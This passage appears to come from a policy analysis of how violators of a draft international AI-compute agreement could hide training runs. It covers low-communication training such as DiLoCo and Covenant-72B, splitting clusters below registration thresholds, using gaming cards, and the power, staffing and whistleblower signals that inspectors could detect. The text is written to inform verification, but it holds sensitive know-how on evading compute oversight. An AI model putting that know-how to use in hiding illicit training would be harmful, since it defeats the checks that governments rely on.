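Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting each group of chips send its corrections when they are ready, but some corrections are then out of date. Researchers have developed it mainly for chips at separate sites. Rahman cites two studies in which mixed hardware did not make the trained model worse. He gives no measurements of the speed lost at a single site, so the percentages here are calculations for ideal conditions, and real losses would probably be larger. In the scenarios he modelled, a mixed cluster never did better than a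 uniform one. A violator would therefore mix chips only if it could not get enough of one type.

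## What is lost when the chips are spread over many small sites?

Splitting a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, between two small sites loses little, but the losses grow quickly as sites are added. The most detailed public estimate implies that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 75,000 H100s spread over thousands of small groups, while 2,000 H100s in one building could finish it in the same time.

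An owner might accept such losses because small sites are harder to find and the draft agreement requires registration only above sixteen H100-equivalents (16-bit). Splitting a cluster would still break the agreement. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. But if inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

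### Why ordinary training fails over the internet

Ordinary training of a 70-billion-parameter model has to average 140 gigabytes of corrections after every step. A connection of 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home or small office, takes about three hours to send that much and another three to receive the average. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens at four million tokens per step takes 350,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take almost 250 years.

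At 25 gigabits per second, the exchanges would still take about a year. The draft uses this speed to decide when separate machines count as one cluster. MIRI says the drafters chose it because it is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any connection outside a data center. They assumed that slower connections would be useless for training large models, which is true of ordinary training but not of newer methods.

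### How low-communication training works

The best-known of these methods is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe a round of it roughly as follows:

1. Every node, meaning a self-contained group of chips, starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for a fixed number of steps. Thirty is a typical number.
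3. Each node works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round. This difference is its update.
4. The nodes average their updates.
5. The training program applies the average to the shared model, and every node continues from the result.

The last step uses momentum, so it also carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. This gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

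With 30 local steps, the nodes exchange data a thirtieth as often, but that is still too much data for an ordinary internet connection. Charles and colleagues simulated the training of a 405-billion-parameter model at large sites and calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing half of the time. Ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits per second, DiLoCo with 100 local steps needed 2.0, and DiLoCo with 300 needed 0.7. Small nodes need less bandwidth because each step takes them longer, but they also have to compress the data they exchange.

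*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used one of the strongest forms of compression so far. A node sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes in an update and rounds each to 2 bits. Recording each change's position takes another 12 bits, so 896 bits replace 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each. This makes the update 146 times smaller (or 73 times smaller than an update in 16-bit numbers). The node keeps a record of what it did not send and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes arrive late instead of disappearing.

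Compressed this way, the update for a 70-billion-parameter model is 1.9 gigabytes, which takes two and a half minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. A node of sixteen H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would take about 13 minutes to compute 30 steps of the size Lidin and colleagues used. Communication therefore takes a modest part of each round, as long as the node does not have to download much more than it sends.

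The nodes can also keep computing during the exchange. In a variant called Streaming DiLoCo, the training program divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. Each fragment comes back slightly out of date, which does little harm if the delay is only a few steps.

Overlapping without fragments seems risky. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried it on models with 1.5 billion parameters, and training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The overlap also saved almost no time on slow connections. The Streaming DiLoCo paper recommends a delay of at most five steps, and a slow transfer can take much longer than that.

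### What the experiments have shown

In the published tests, Google's researchers compared their methods carefully with ordinary training, but on small models, while Lidin and colleagues trained a much larger model over the real internet without a matched comparison.

| Source | Largest model | Copies trained separately | Largest run (FLOP) | Connection | Matched single-site run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
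| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion parameters | Up to 8 | 1.2 × 10^22 | Slow links simulated | Yes |
| Douillard and colleagues | 9 billion | Mostly 8 | 3 × 10^22 | Data-center network | Yes |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 | Internet | No |

Charles and colleagues trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They compared the loss, or training error, at each size with the loss from ordinary training on the same amount of text.

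| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Using two copies carries no penalty for larger models, and the penalty for using more copies shrinks as the model grows. This trend is less clear at the largest sizes, where the penalty for four copies was slightly higher at 10 billion parameters than at 4 billion. However, the team predicted the settings for these two sizes instead of tuning them individually.

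These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, at 20 tokens per parameter, a 1.1% higher loss is equivalent to wasting about 20% of the compute. The 3.9% penalty for the smallest model is equivalent to wasting more than half.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) examines training when nodes fail or run at different speeds. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, one stalled node holds up all the others. In the decoupled version, a central program collects fragments of the model from whichever nodes are ready, gives more weight to nodes that have processed more text, and sends back the result while training continues.

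In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, the system with eight nodes spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues without failed chips. A model with 5 billion parameters did about equally well on standard tests either way. In a smaller experiment on two generations of Google's chips, the faster nodes no longer had to wait for the slower ones, and the model was about as good as when they waited. Both results would help an owner with mixed or unreliable hardware.

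But the system is designed for the fast networks between data centers. It sends one twenty-fourth of the model at every step, which is almost 6 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers. Sending that much takes about eight minutes at 100 megabits per second. Someone using ordinary internet connections would have to add compression, which Douillard and colleagues did not test.

### What Covenant-72B adds

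Covenant-72B is the largest published run of this kind, according to Rahman's May 2026 study. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the MIRI draft's limit for new training. On average, 17 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so every site would have been at least slightly above the draft's registration threshold.

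Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training that relies on contributions from a community. Covenant-72B was trained the second way. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did over the course of the run. The organisers therefore had to test each update for cheating or copying. A hidden cluster with one owner could skip these tests, but it could not recruit openly.

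Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The share was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters. These percentages measure how long the chips were computing, not how much of their peak speed they used. The published batch size implies that eight B200s performed useful operations at only about 24% of their 16-bit peak during the 20 minutes.

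The communication time also seems too short for the stated connection speeds. The published compression settings imply that each update was about 2 gigabytes. At the stated limits, a participant would need almost two and a half minutes to upload one update and about ten minutes to download those of 19 others. The real connections were probably faster, so the run is weaker evidence about sites with only 100 megabits per second.

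Nobody trained the same model as Covenant-72B on the same data at a single site, so there is no direct measure of how much quality was lost by spreading out the training. Lidin and colleagues instead compare it with two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, Meta's Llama 2 70B and LLM360's K2. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above both, but did somewhat worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 1.4 trillion for K2. These results may mean that little quality was lost, or that better training data made up for the loss. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled".

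The run does show that a model of this size can be trained using compressed updates sent over the internet by about 20 groups, which was in doubt a few years earlier.

### Rahman's efficiency model

Rahman combined these results into a model of what a violator could do with nodes of at most sixteen H100-equivalents (16-bit), connected at 100 megabits per second. He calculates quality-adjusted compute, which is the amount that an efficient single-site run would need to produce an equally good model:

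quality-adjusted compute = operations performed × efficiency × model-size penalty

Efficiency is itself the product of several factors:

- Infrequent exchange lets the copies drift apart. The factor is 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of local steps and α becomes smaller as models grow. For a 250-billion-parameter model and 50 local steps, it is about 0.91.
- Compression makes the updates less exact. Based on Covenant-72B, Rahman sets this factor at 0.99 for 150-fold compression.
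- Copies trained on different text find different solutions, and their average can be worse than either. Rahman compares this to two walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position is on the hill between them. The factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and usually causes most of the loss.
- If one node is too small for the model, several nodes can share a copy. They then have to compress the intermediate results that they send one another, which adds a further loss.

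Spreading the chips limits model size because DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at every node. Senghaas (2025) also notes this limitation. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters, which sixteen H100s can barely hold. The best model for 10^26 FLOP has about 900 billion, which they can't hold. An owner with small nodes has to train a smaller model on far more text, and the result is worse than the same amount of computation could produce with a larger model.

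The table gives the cheapest arrangement that Rahman found for each limit. The last column is calculated from his figures, which imply that the chips run for 740 days at 40% of their 8-bit peak. The 34 nodes contain GH200s, which compute as fast as H100s but have more memory.

| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Chips | Hardware cost | Efficiency | Quality-adjusted compute | Chips needed at one site for the same work |
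|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 25 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 200 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,000 |

The lowest limit hardly depends on low-communication training. A single node of sixteen H100s, running in 8-bit arithmetic for 740 days, could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP alone. Adding a second node takes the run past 10^24 FLOP. Charles and colleagues found no loss from two copies at 10 billion parameters, so an efficiency of 0.80 may be too pessimistic.

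The draft's limit for further training of existing models is even lower, at 10^23 FLOP. One node could reach it in about three months using 8-bit arithmetic.

At 10^25 FLOP, divergence between the copies greatly reduces efficiency. Infrequent exchange and compression together lower it by less than 10%, so nearly all of the drop to 0.37 comes from averaging 34 copies. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to runs with up to eight copies provides some independent support. It gives an efficiency of about 0.44 when extended to 34 copies, though no one has tested it with that many.

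The efficiency figure in the third row leaves out most of the waiting, which is why 4,706 nodes seem more efficient than 34. At 40% utilisation, 75,296 H100s would perform 3.8 × 10^27 operations in 740 days, and 39% of that is 1.5 × 10^27, 15 times what Rahman counts. The chips presumably spend the rest of the time waiting for the connection, because pairs of nodes share each copy of the model and all the copies exchange updates every three steps. At one site, the same chips could finish the run in about three weeks.

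Slower connections make the hardware much more expensive. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman estimates a hardware cost of $13 million at one gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. Latency hardly matters, because each transfer takes much longer than a signal takes to arrive.

Larger nodes would also reduce the losses at 10^26, as Rahman notes. A violator subject to SB 53 but not the MIRI draft would have no reason to use such tiny nodes. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger, ten-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites. Each site would still be a very large data center, so splitting the run this way would solve a power shortage but do little to hide it from detection.

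### Would the models match the frontier?

Rahman's figures do not support his conclusion that violators could train models "as capable as current frontier models" on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. His most expensive run yields 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute, which is what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

Rahman replies that the quality adjustment is too harsh. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards, so some overtraining is useful. This is a reasonable point, and it also makes it slightly unfair to compare the adjusted figure with a frontier model's unadjusted compute, since the frontier model is probably overtrained too. But Rahman defends only modest overtraining, and by his measure the 10^25 run is overtrained by a factor of 7 and the 10^26 run by a factor of 51.

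The claim would still fail without the adjustment. The run would then count as 10^26 FLOP, more than the 6.6 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 but only a fifth of its estimate for Grok 4. Both models came out in 2025, before the paper, while a violator who started when the paper appeared would finish in 2028.

The claim about thresholds is much better supported than the claim about capability. Violators could exceed an agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP on training without coming near the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor chips, also says it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the largest developers, but warns that large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

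### How far the estimates reach beyond the evidence

Rahman takes his main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. He extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He says the exact values are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The effect of splitting each model across several nodes is especially hard to predict. With eight nodes per copy and cautious assumptions about compression, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 nodes is 49% below his best guess.

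He replies that his extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, and that Covenant-72B did better than his model expected. He first assumed 16-fold compression, then raised this to 150-fold after seeing the results. Covenant-72B is good evidence that strong compression can work for a large model. It is little evidence about divergence, the biggest loss in his model, because it had about as many copies as the experiments he already relied on. It also lacks a matched comparison, so it cannot support a figure as precise as a 1% loss from compression.

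This kind of compression is hard to extend to many nodes in practice, because each participant in Covenant-72B downloaded everyone else's update, so the traffic into each site grew with the number of participants. With 34 nodes and the 160-billion-parameter model that Rahman assumes for 10^25, the downloads would take more than three hours per exchange at 100 megabits per second. A central server could average the updates and compress the result again, but that would introduce a second loss, which Covenant-72B did not measure.

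The two-year duration is another generous assumption. Rahman reasons that a run should be short enough that someone who started later with better methods would not overtake it. At today's rate of progress, that limits a run to about four and a half months. He gets 740 days by assuming that an agreement would slow progress in hardware and software by more than 75%. He accepts that a longer run gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time, but says even six-month runs would exceed the limits "by wide margins".

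That reply needs qualifying, because his cheapest arrangements only just reach their targets in 740 days. In six months, the two-node cluster would perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the draft's limit. To pass 10^24 in that time, a violator would need roughly ten nodes of GH200s, costing about $9 million. A company or a state could still afford that, so the conclusion holds for the draft's limit. For 10^26, a shorter run would need several times the 4,706 nodes required over 740 days, and even 4,706 is far beyond anything tested.

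A network with more nodes also needs more people to keep the secret. In its April summary of his research, MIRI argued that a hidden network would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one. In the published paper, the network needs fewer than five thousand nodes for 10^26 and only two for 10^24, so MIRI's argument offers little reassurance at the lower limit.

Rahman names two more assumptions that favor the violator. The first is that there is enough good text to train on. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than developers have so far been able to collect from the open web, and repeating text would make the models moderately worse. The second is that all nodes finish each round on time. His defense of this assumption is convincing, because Douillard and colleagues have shown that training can continue without the nodes that finish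 late.

### What gaming cards would change

Rahman's list of possible nodes contains chips from Nvidia, Google and Huawei, all made for data centers. His public simulator lets users enter other hardware, but the paper gives no results for gaming cards.

Matching the 16-bit speed of sixteen H100s would take 96 RTX 4090s. Together, those cards have 2,304 gigabytes of memory, as much as the sixteen GH200s in Rahman's better nodes, so they could hold a model with about 144 billion parameters. If Rahman's efficiency factors applied to them, four nodes of 96 cards each, or 384 cards, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 740 days at 40% utilisation. A single site would need about 240 cards to do the same in that time.

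Splitting the cluster would also reduce the worst problem with gaming cards, their long idle time in very large clusters, because each node has its own supply of text. If a node of 96 cards processed 192 passages per step, the same number as each participant in Covenant-72B, and cut each passage into four slices, a single pipeline through all 96 cards would be idle only about 11% of the time. The Tsinghua team also ran 96 RTX 5090s successfully, though with a much smaller model.

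The advantage disappears if the sites become very small. A server with eight RTX 4090s, which would fit in a house or office, has 192 gigabytes of GPU memory and can hold a model with about 12 billion parameters. Moving part of the model into the server's ordinary memory would make room for more parameters but slow training. A violator would need at least 30 such sites to reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, even without any loss from divergence, which is worse for small models. The 12-billion-parameter model would have to process about 14 trillion tokens, almost 60 times the usual amount for its size.

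## Do less efficient chips make a hidden cluster easier to see?

Less efficient chips make a cluster easier to see because they use more electricity, but the difference matters mainly in large runs. Gaming cards need almost four times as much power as H100s to do the same training in the same time. In a run of 10^25 FLOP over 180 days, switching to them raises the load from about 2.5 megawatts (MW) to almost 10 MW, which an ordinary business could still use. In a run the size of Grok 4's, it raises the load from about 125 MW to 480 MW.

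Power use is the most useful single measure of a cluster's signature because nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's analysts count cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate a site's power use, and from that they estimate its computing speed.

### From training compute to electricity

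The power a training run needs follows from its size:

average power = total FLOP × overhead ÷ (time × utilisation × spreading efficiency × FLOP per joule)

- FLOP per joule is the chip's peak speed divided by its rated power. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.41 trillion per joule.
- Spreading efficiency is the share of the work that still counts after the losses from dividing a run among several sites. It is 1 for a single site.
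- Overhead is the power of the whole site divided by the rated power of its chips.

Overhead is the power used by equipment other than the AI chips and by cooling and other building systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), estimates that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW. That is 1,200 watts per H100, of which the chip itself uses 700 and other equipment, such as processors, memory and fans, uses 500. Epoch AI adds 20% to 50% for cooling and other building systems, with an average of 30% across the 96 large sites in its data. Using that average, a site's total power is about 2.2 times what its AI chips use (1,200/700 × 1.3). If the 6 MW already includes cooling, the totals below are about 30% too high.

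A training run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s over 180 days (15.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation needs 10^25 × 2.2 ÷ (15.6 million × 0.4 × 1 × 1.41 trillion), or about 2.5 million watts. The table shows the same calculation for other chips, using the 16-bit speeds and power ratings given earlier.

| Chip | Trillion FLOP per joule | Chips needed | Power of the chips alone | Power of the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
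| B300 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.9 MW | 1.9 MW |
| H100 | 1.41 | 1,630 | 1.1 MW | 2.5 MW |
| A100 | 0.78 | 5,150 | 2.1 MW | 4.5 MW |
| V100 | 0.42 | 12,900 | 3.9 MW | 8.5 MW |
| RTX 5090 | 0.37 | 7,650 | 4.4 MW | 9.7 MW |
| RTX 4090 | 0.37 | 9,740 | 4.4 MW | 9.6 MW |

The last column applies the same assumed overhead to every chip. This seems about right for new data-center chips. SemiAnalysis' figure for a B300 with its share of the server works out to 840 watts per H100-equivalent (8-bit), before cooling. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site by computing speed, work out to 850 watts. There is no similar check for V100s and gaming cards, whose servers may need proportionally less or more.

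Gaming cards are slightly less efficient than the V100, a chip from 2017. Training in 8 bits could halve the power an H100 cluster needs, to about 1.3 MW. That would increase its efficiency advantage over A100 and V100 clusters, which don't have this option.

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The table shows slower growth for 16-bit computation, by a factor of about 1.2 a year between the V100 and the B300. The faster trend may partly reflect the move to shorter number formats. An inspector should therefore check which number format a forecast assumes before using it to predict how much power a future cluster will need.

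The formula also assumes that chips always draw their rated power. Chips draw less while waiting for data, so the results are somewhat too high for clusters with a lot of idle time. Epoch AI says large AI data centers use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, although a cluster built for one long training run would probably be busier.

### How the difference grows with the run

Less efficient chips multiply the power of every run by the same factor, so they add little load when the run is small. The next table gives the whole site's power for 180-day runs.

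| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.25 MW | 2.5 MW | 25 MW | 125 MW |
| A100 | 0.45 MW | 4.5 MW | 45 MW | 230 MW |
| V100 | 0.85 MW | 8.5 MW | 85 MW | 420 MW |
| RTX 4090, 40% utilisation | 0.96 MW | 9.6 MW | 96 MW | 480 MW |
| RTX 4090, 20% utilisation | 1.9 MW | 19 MW | 190 MW | 960 MW |

Replacing H100s with RTX 4090s adds only 0.7 MW of power demand at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but more than 350 MW at the scale of Grok 4.

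Scher and Thiergart compare 6 MW to the electricity use of about 5,500 American homes. By that measure, a training run of 10^25 FLOP draws as much power as 2,300 homes if it uses H100s and 8,800 if it uses RTX 4090s. Commercial buildings are a better comparison for a single site. Very roughly, a very large office tower averages one or two megawatts and a car factory 10 to 30, though buildings vary widely. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. Any cluster in the 10^25 column could therefore resemble a common kind of building in its power use, with the possible exception of gaming cards that do useful work less than half the time.

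The larger a training run is, the fewer ordinary sites use as much power. Epoch AI says 50 MW is enough for a small city like Albany, New York. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need half that much power on H100s and about twice that much on RTX 4090s. At this scale, a site using H100s could look like one more industrial customer, while one using RTX 4090s could need a power connection that the local grid operator would have to plan for.

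The row for 20% utilisation probably overstates how well gaming cards would perform in the largest runs. In the earlier example, 175,000 RTX 4090s were idle about 85% of the time. If they reached 70% utilisation while busy, as in the test by Sun and colleagues, they would average about 10%. By the earlier pipeline formula, doubling the number of cards would double the cluster's maximum power but increase its output by only about 8%. Such a cluster could not reach 10^26 FLOP in 180 days with any number of cards unless its owner changed the training method or used much larger steps.

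Less efficient chips can make some other parts of the signature harder to see, including spending. At Rahman's prices of $25,000 per H100 and $7,000 per A100, the chips for the 10^25 run would cost about $41 million with H100s and $36 million with A100s. RTX 4090s at $2,000 each would cost about $19 million. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost $1.1 million with H100s and $4.2 million with RTX 4090s, so the gaming cards would add $3.1 million for electricity but save about $22 million on chips. Banks looking for large payments would therefore have less to find if the violator used gaming cards.

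Cooling can also make older chips easier to hide. Some of the newest accelerators need liquid cooling, which Scher and Thiergart note might make a site stand out. Older generations and some H100s can be cooled with air, so their cooling may look more like that of an ordinary server hall, though there would be more of it. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could hide the difference anyway.

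### What an observer can infer from a power reading

An observer can use the formula in reverse to estimate how many operations a site performed from its measured energy use, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. They say the measurement could come from grid data obtained by spies or from devices that measure activity on the grid.

Converting power draw into training compute is uncertain because the observer usually doesn't know which chips a site contains. A site that draws 2.5 MW for 180 days could perform 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 2 × 10^25 in 8-bit, if it contains H100s at 40% utilisation, but only 2.6 × 10^24 if it contains RTX 4090s. It may also contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center electricity went to computing other than AI.

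The same uncertainty exists at sites that aren't hidden. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power (the power that goes to computing equipment), or about 1,190 watts each. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or about 440 watts each. Power would then have grown by two-thirds and computing speed would have more than quadrupled, so an observer who saw only the power would greatly underestimate the growth in computing speed.

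To avoid underestimating a suspected site, inspectors would have to assume that it has the most efficient chips its owner could have obtained. A cluster of old chips would then look more dangerous than it is, which might help inspectors justify a visit. But the same assumption would also produce false alarms at ordinary data centers.

### When power limits the run more than chips do

China's stock of smuggled chips is so large that electricity would be the main obstacle to using it all at one site. Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit). A single site would need about 1,000 MW, including cooling, if all the chips were H100s, or about 720 MW if they were as efficient as B300s. The real stock is a mixture that also includes less efficient A100s, so it could well need close to 1,000 MW.

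Such a site would be the fifth-largest AI data center in the world by computing speed, just ahead of a Google site in Oklahoma with 637,000 H100-equivalents. In 180 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. That is eight times the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and more than the earlier extrapolation for the largest training run of mid-2026.

No one has shown that a site of this size could stay secret. Rahman says frontier data centers cannot be hidden because they use too much power and space. Astral Codex Ten says the same of the giant sites that hold most existing chips, which use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. This seems right for a new site of about 1,000 MW, because the cooling equipment alone would cover a large area and the site would need its own power lines or generators.

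A less conspicuous site would need only a small part of the stock of smuggled chips. Suppose observers reliably notice any undeclared site above 10 MW and miss everything below it. With 10 MW, a violator could run 6,500 H100s and perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. This would use about 1% of the smuggled chips and leave the rest without power. The same amount of power would allow 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP with A100s and about 10^25 with RTX 4090s. If the threshold were 50 MW, the violator could perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP with H100s and would still use only 5% of the stock.

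A violator at one site would therefore reach the power limit long before running out of smuggled chips. Neither power nor chip supply matters much at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because reaching it takes about 160 H100s and a quarter of a megawatt for 180 days.

To keep up with the frontier, a violator would have to overcome both limits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, projects that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The median smuggling estimate is about a quarter of that.

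As chips become more efficient, power will limit hidden clusters less. According to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, China might hold back 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2029. These would need about 2,300 MW if they were H100s, but about 850 MW at the efficiency that Epoch AI expects in Omaha in 2028, with 30% added for cooling. That is still as much power as a large city uses, but this stock is also more than twice the size of the smuggled one. A violator's chips would probably be older than those in Omaha, because a hidden stock can't be upgraded easily once an agreement tracks new production.

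### A longer run needs less power

An owner can reduce a cluster's power draw by training for longer. On H100s at a single site, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 45 MW for 100 days, 25 MW for 180 days, 12 MW for a year or 6 MW for 740 days. The total energy is the same in each case.

The number of hardware failures also stays the same however long the run takes, because it depends on the total hours the chips work. Rahman derives a rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours from Meta's Llama 3 figures. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have about 140 failures on H100s, 450 on A100s, 840 on RTX 4090s and 1,100 on V100s, whether it took six months or two years. The figures for older chips and gaming cards could be too low. Each failure that needs a replacement part leaves another trace for someone watching the repair trade.

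Whether a longer run at lower power is harder to detect depends on how observers find clusters. If they notice only sites above a certain size, a 6 MW site might go unnoticed where a 45 MW site would not.

If the chance of discovery each day is proportional to power, the total risk depends on how much energy the run uses. Running at half the power for twice as long carries the same risk, while less efficient chips increase it. Suppose an H100 cluster had a 10% chance of being found during a run. An RTX 4090 cluster doing the same work would use 3.9 times as much energy and have about a 33% chance of being found.

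If the main danger is that someone will talk, a longer run is riskier. At a constant 2% chance of exposure per month, the total chance is 11% after six months and 39% after 740 days. The 2% is only an illustration, because no one has published a measured rate.

Rahman also weighs the greater exposure of a long run against the extra hardware, money and sites that a faster one needs, but without putting numbers on them. He concludes that some violators, including those training the most capable models, would probably choose runs close to the maximum useful length. That maximum is about two years only under an agreement strict enough to slow progress elsewhere.

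### Many sites use more power in total

Spreading the chips across sites makes each site harder to notice but increases the project's total power use. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1,200 watts per chip, a node of 16 H100s needs about 19 kilowatts (kW), or 25 kW with cooling, which is roughly the average use of 23 American homes. A node of about the same speed would need 44 kW if built from 50 A100s, or 95 kW if built from 96 RTX 4090s. The latter is as much as almost 90 homes use.

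The next table applies these figures to the networks that Rahman found cheapest for 740-day runs. It compares each network with a single site that does the same useful work using the same type of chip.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Network | Power per node | Total power of the network | Power of a single site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 nodes of 16 H100s | 25 kW | 0.05 MW | 0.04 MW |
| 10^25 | 34 nodes of 16 GH200s | 25 kW | 0.8 MW | 0.3 MW |
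| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 nodes of 50 A100s | 44 kW | 27 MW | 4.2 MW |
| 10^26 | 4,706 nodes of 16 H100s | 25 kW | 116 MW | 3.1 MW |

The table assumes that a GH200 uses as much power as an H100, and that the chips in the first, second and fourth rows train in 8 bits. Training in 8 bits is one reason the single site in the last row needs less power than the one above it, where the A100s have to use 16 bits. The 116 MW is a maximum, because the chips in that network would be waiting most of the time.

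Spreading a 10^24 FLOP training run across many sites adds almost no overhead, and each node uses so little power that searching for it by its heat or electricity use would be hopeless. At 10^26 FLOP, the network uses up to 38 times as much power as a single site. An observer might be more likely to overlook one 3 MW building than thousands of small sites, even though each small site is less conspicuous.

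A state would more plausibly use a moderate number of medium-sized sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers, each drawing about 6 MW. If splitting the run meant it needed 30% more computation, a figure they assume for illustration, the network could still complete a training run of about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, close to the estimate for Grok 4. They think that a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site, and that 6 MW is too little for power monitoring to be useful.

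This is the best reason to doubt that visibility alone would stop a frontier-scale run. The 100,000 chips are about 15% of the median smuggling estimate, and the sites would be no larger than many existing data centers. Scher and Thiergart based their 2024 view on judgement rather than a test of how well observers find sites of this size. They also considered each site separately, but a government would have to equip all 20 at about the same time and keep every one secret for half a year.

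Less efficient chips would make it harder to hide a training run by splitting it across small sites, because the owner would need more sites. If each site could draw at most 10 MW, completing a run the size of Grok 4's in 180 days would take 13 sites with H100s, 23 with A100s, 43 with V100s or 49 with RTX 4090s, not counting any losses from spreading the run out.

### How many people would know?

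Rahman argues that a network of hundreds or thousands of nodes needs a much larger team than a single site, but gives no number. There appears to be no published figure for staff per site either, so any estimate must rely on assumptions.

His network has 625 nodes with 50 A100s each. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, each node would have a failure about every six weeks, and the whole network would have about 15 a day. If half of the failures needed a visit and a technician could make four visits a week, the network would need about 13 technicians. If two people needed three days to set up each node, installation would take 3,750 person-days, or about 60 people for three months. With perhaps 25 engineers, buyers and managers, about 100 people would have worked on the project.

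On the same assumptions, the 34-node network would need only three or four installers for three months and hardly any full-time repair staff. The engineering team could do much of this work. The 4,706-node network would need about 470 installers and more than 30 technicians. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the difference between a small team and several hundred people would remain.

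Many of these workers would not need to know what the machines were for, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers than staff. If 100 people did know and each had a 1% chance of revealing the project, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. With ten people, the chance would be 10%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a government project where everyone faces the same threats and shares the same loyalties. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

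More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If each site had a 1% chance of discovery during the run, the chance of finding at least one would be 29% for 34 sites and almost 100% for 625. Rahman says that inspecting a single node could produce evidence that exposes the rest of the network, though inspectors would have to link that node to the others.

### Which signals grow with what

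| Signal | What makes it stronger | Effect of older chips or gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
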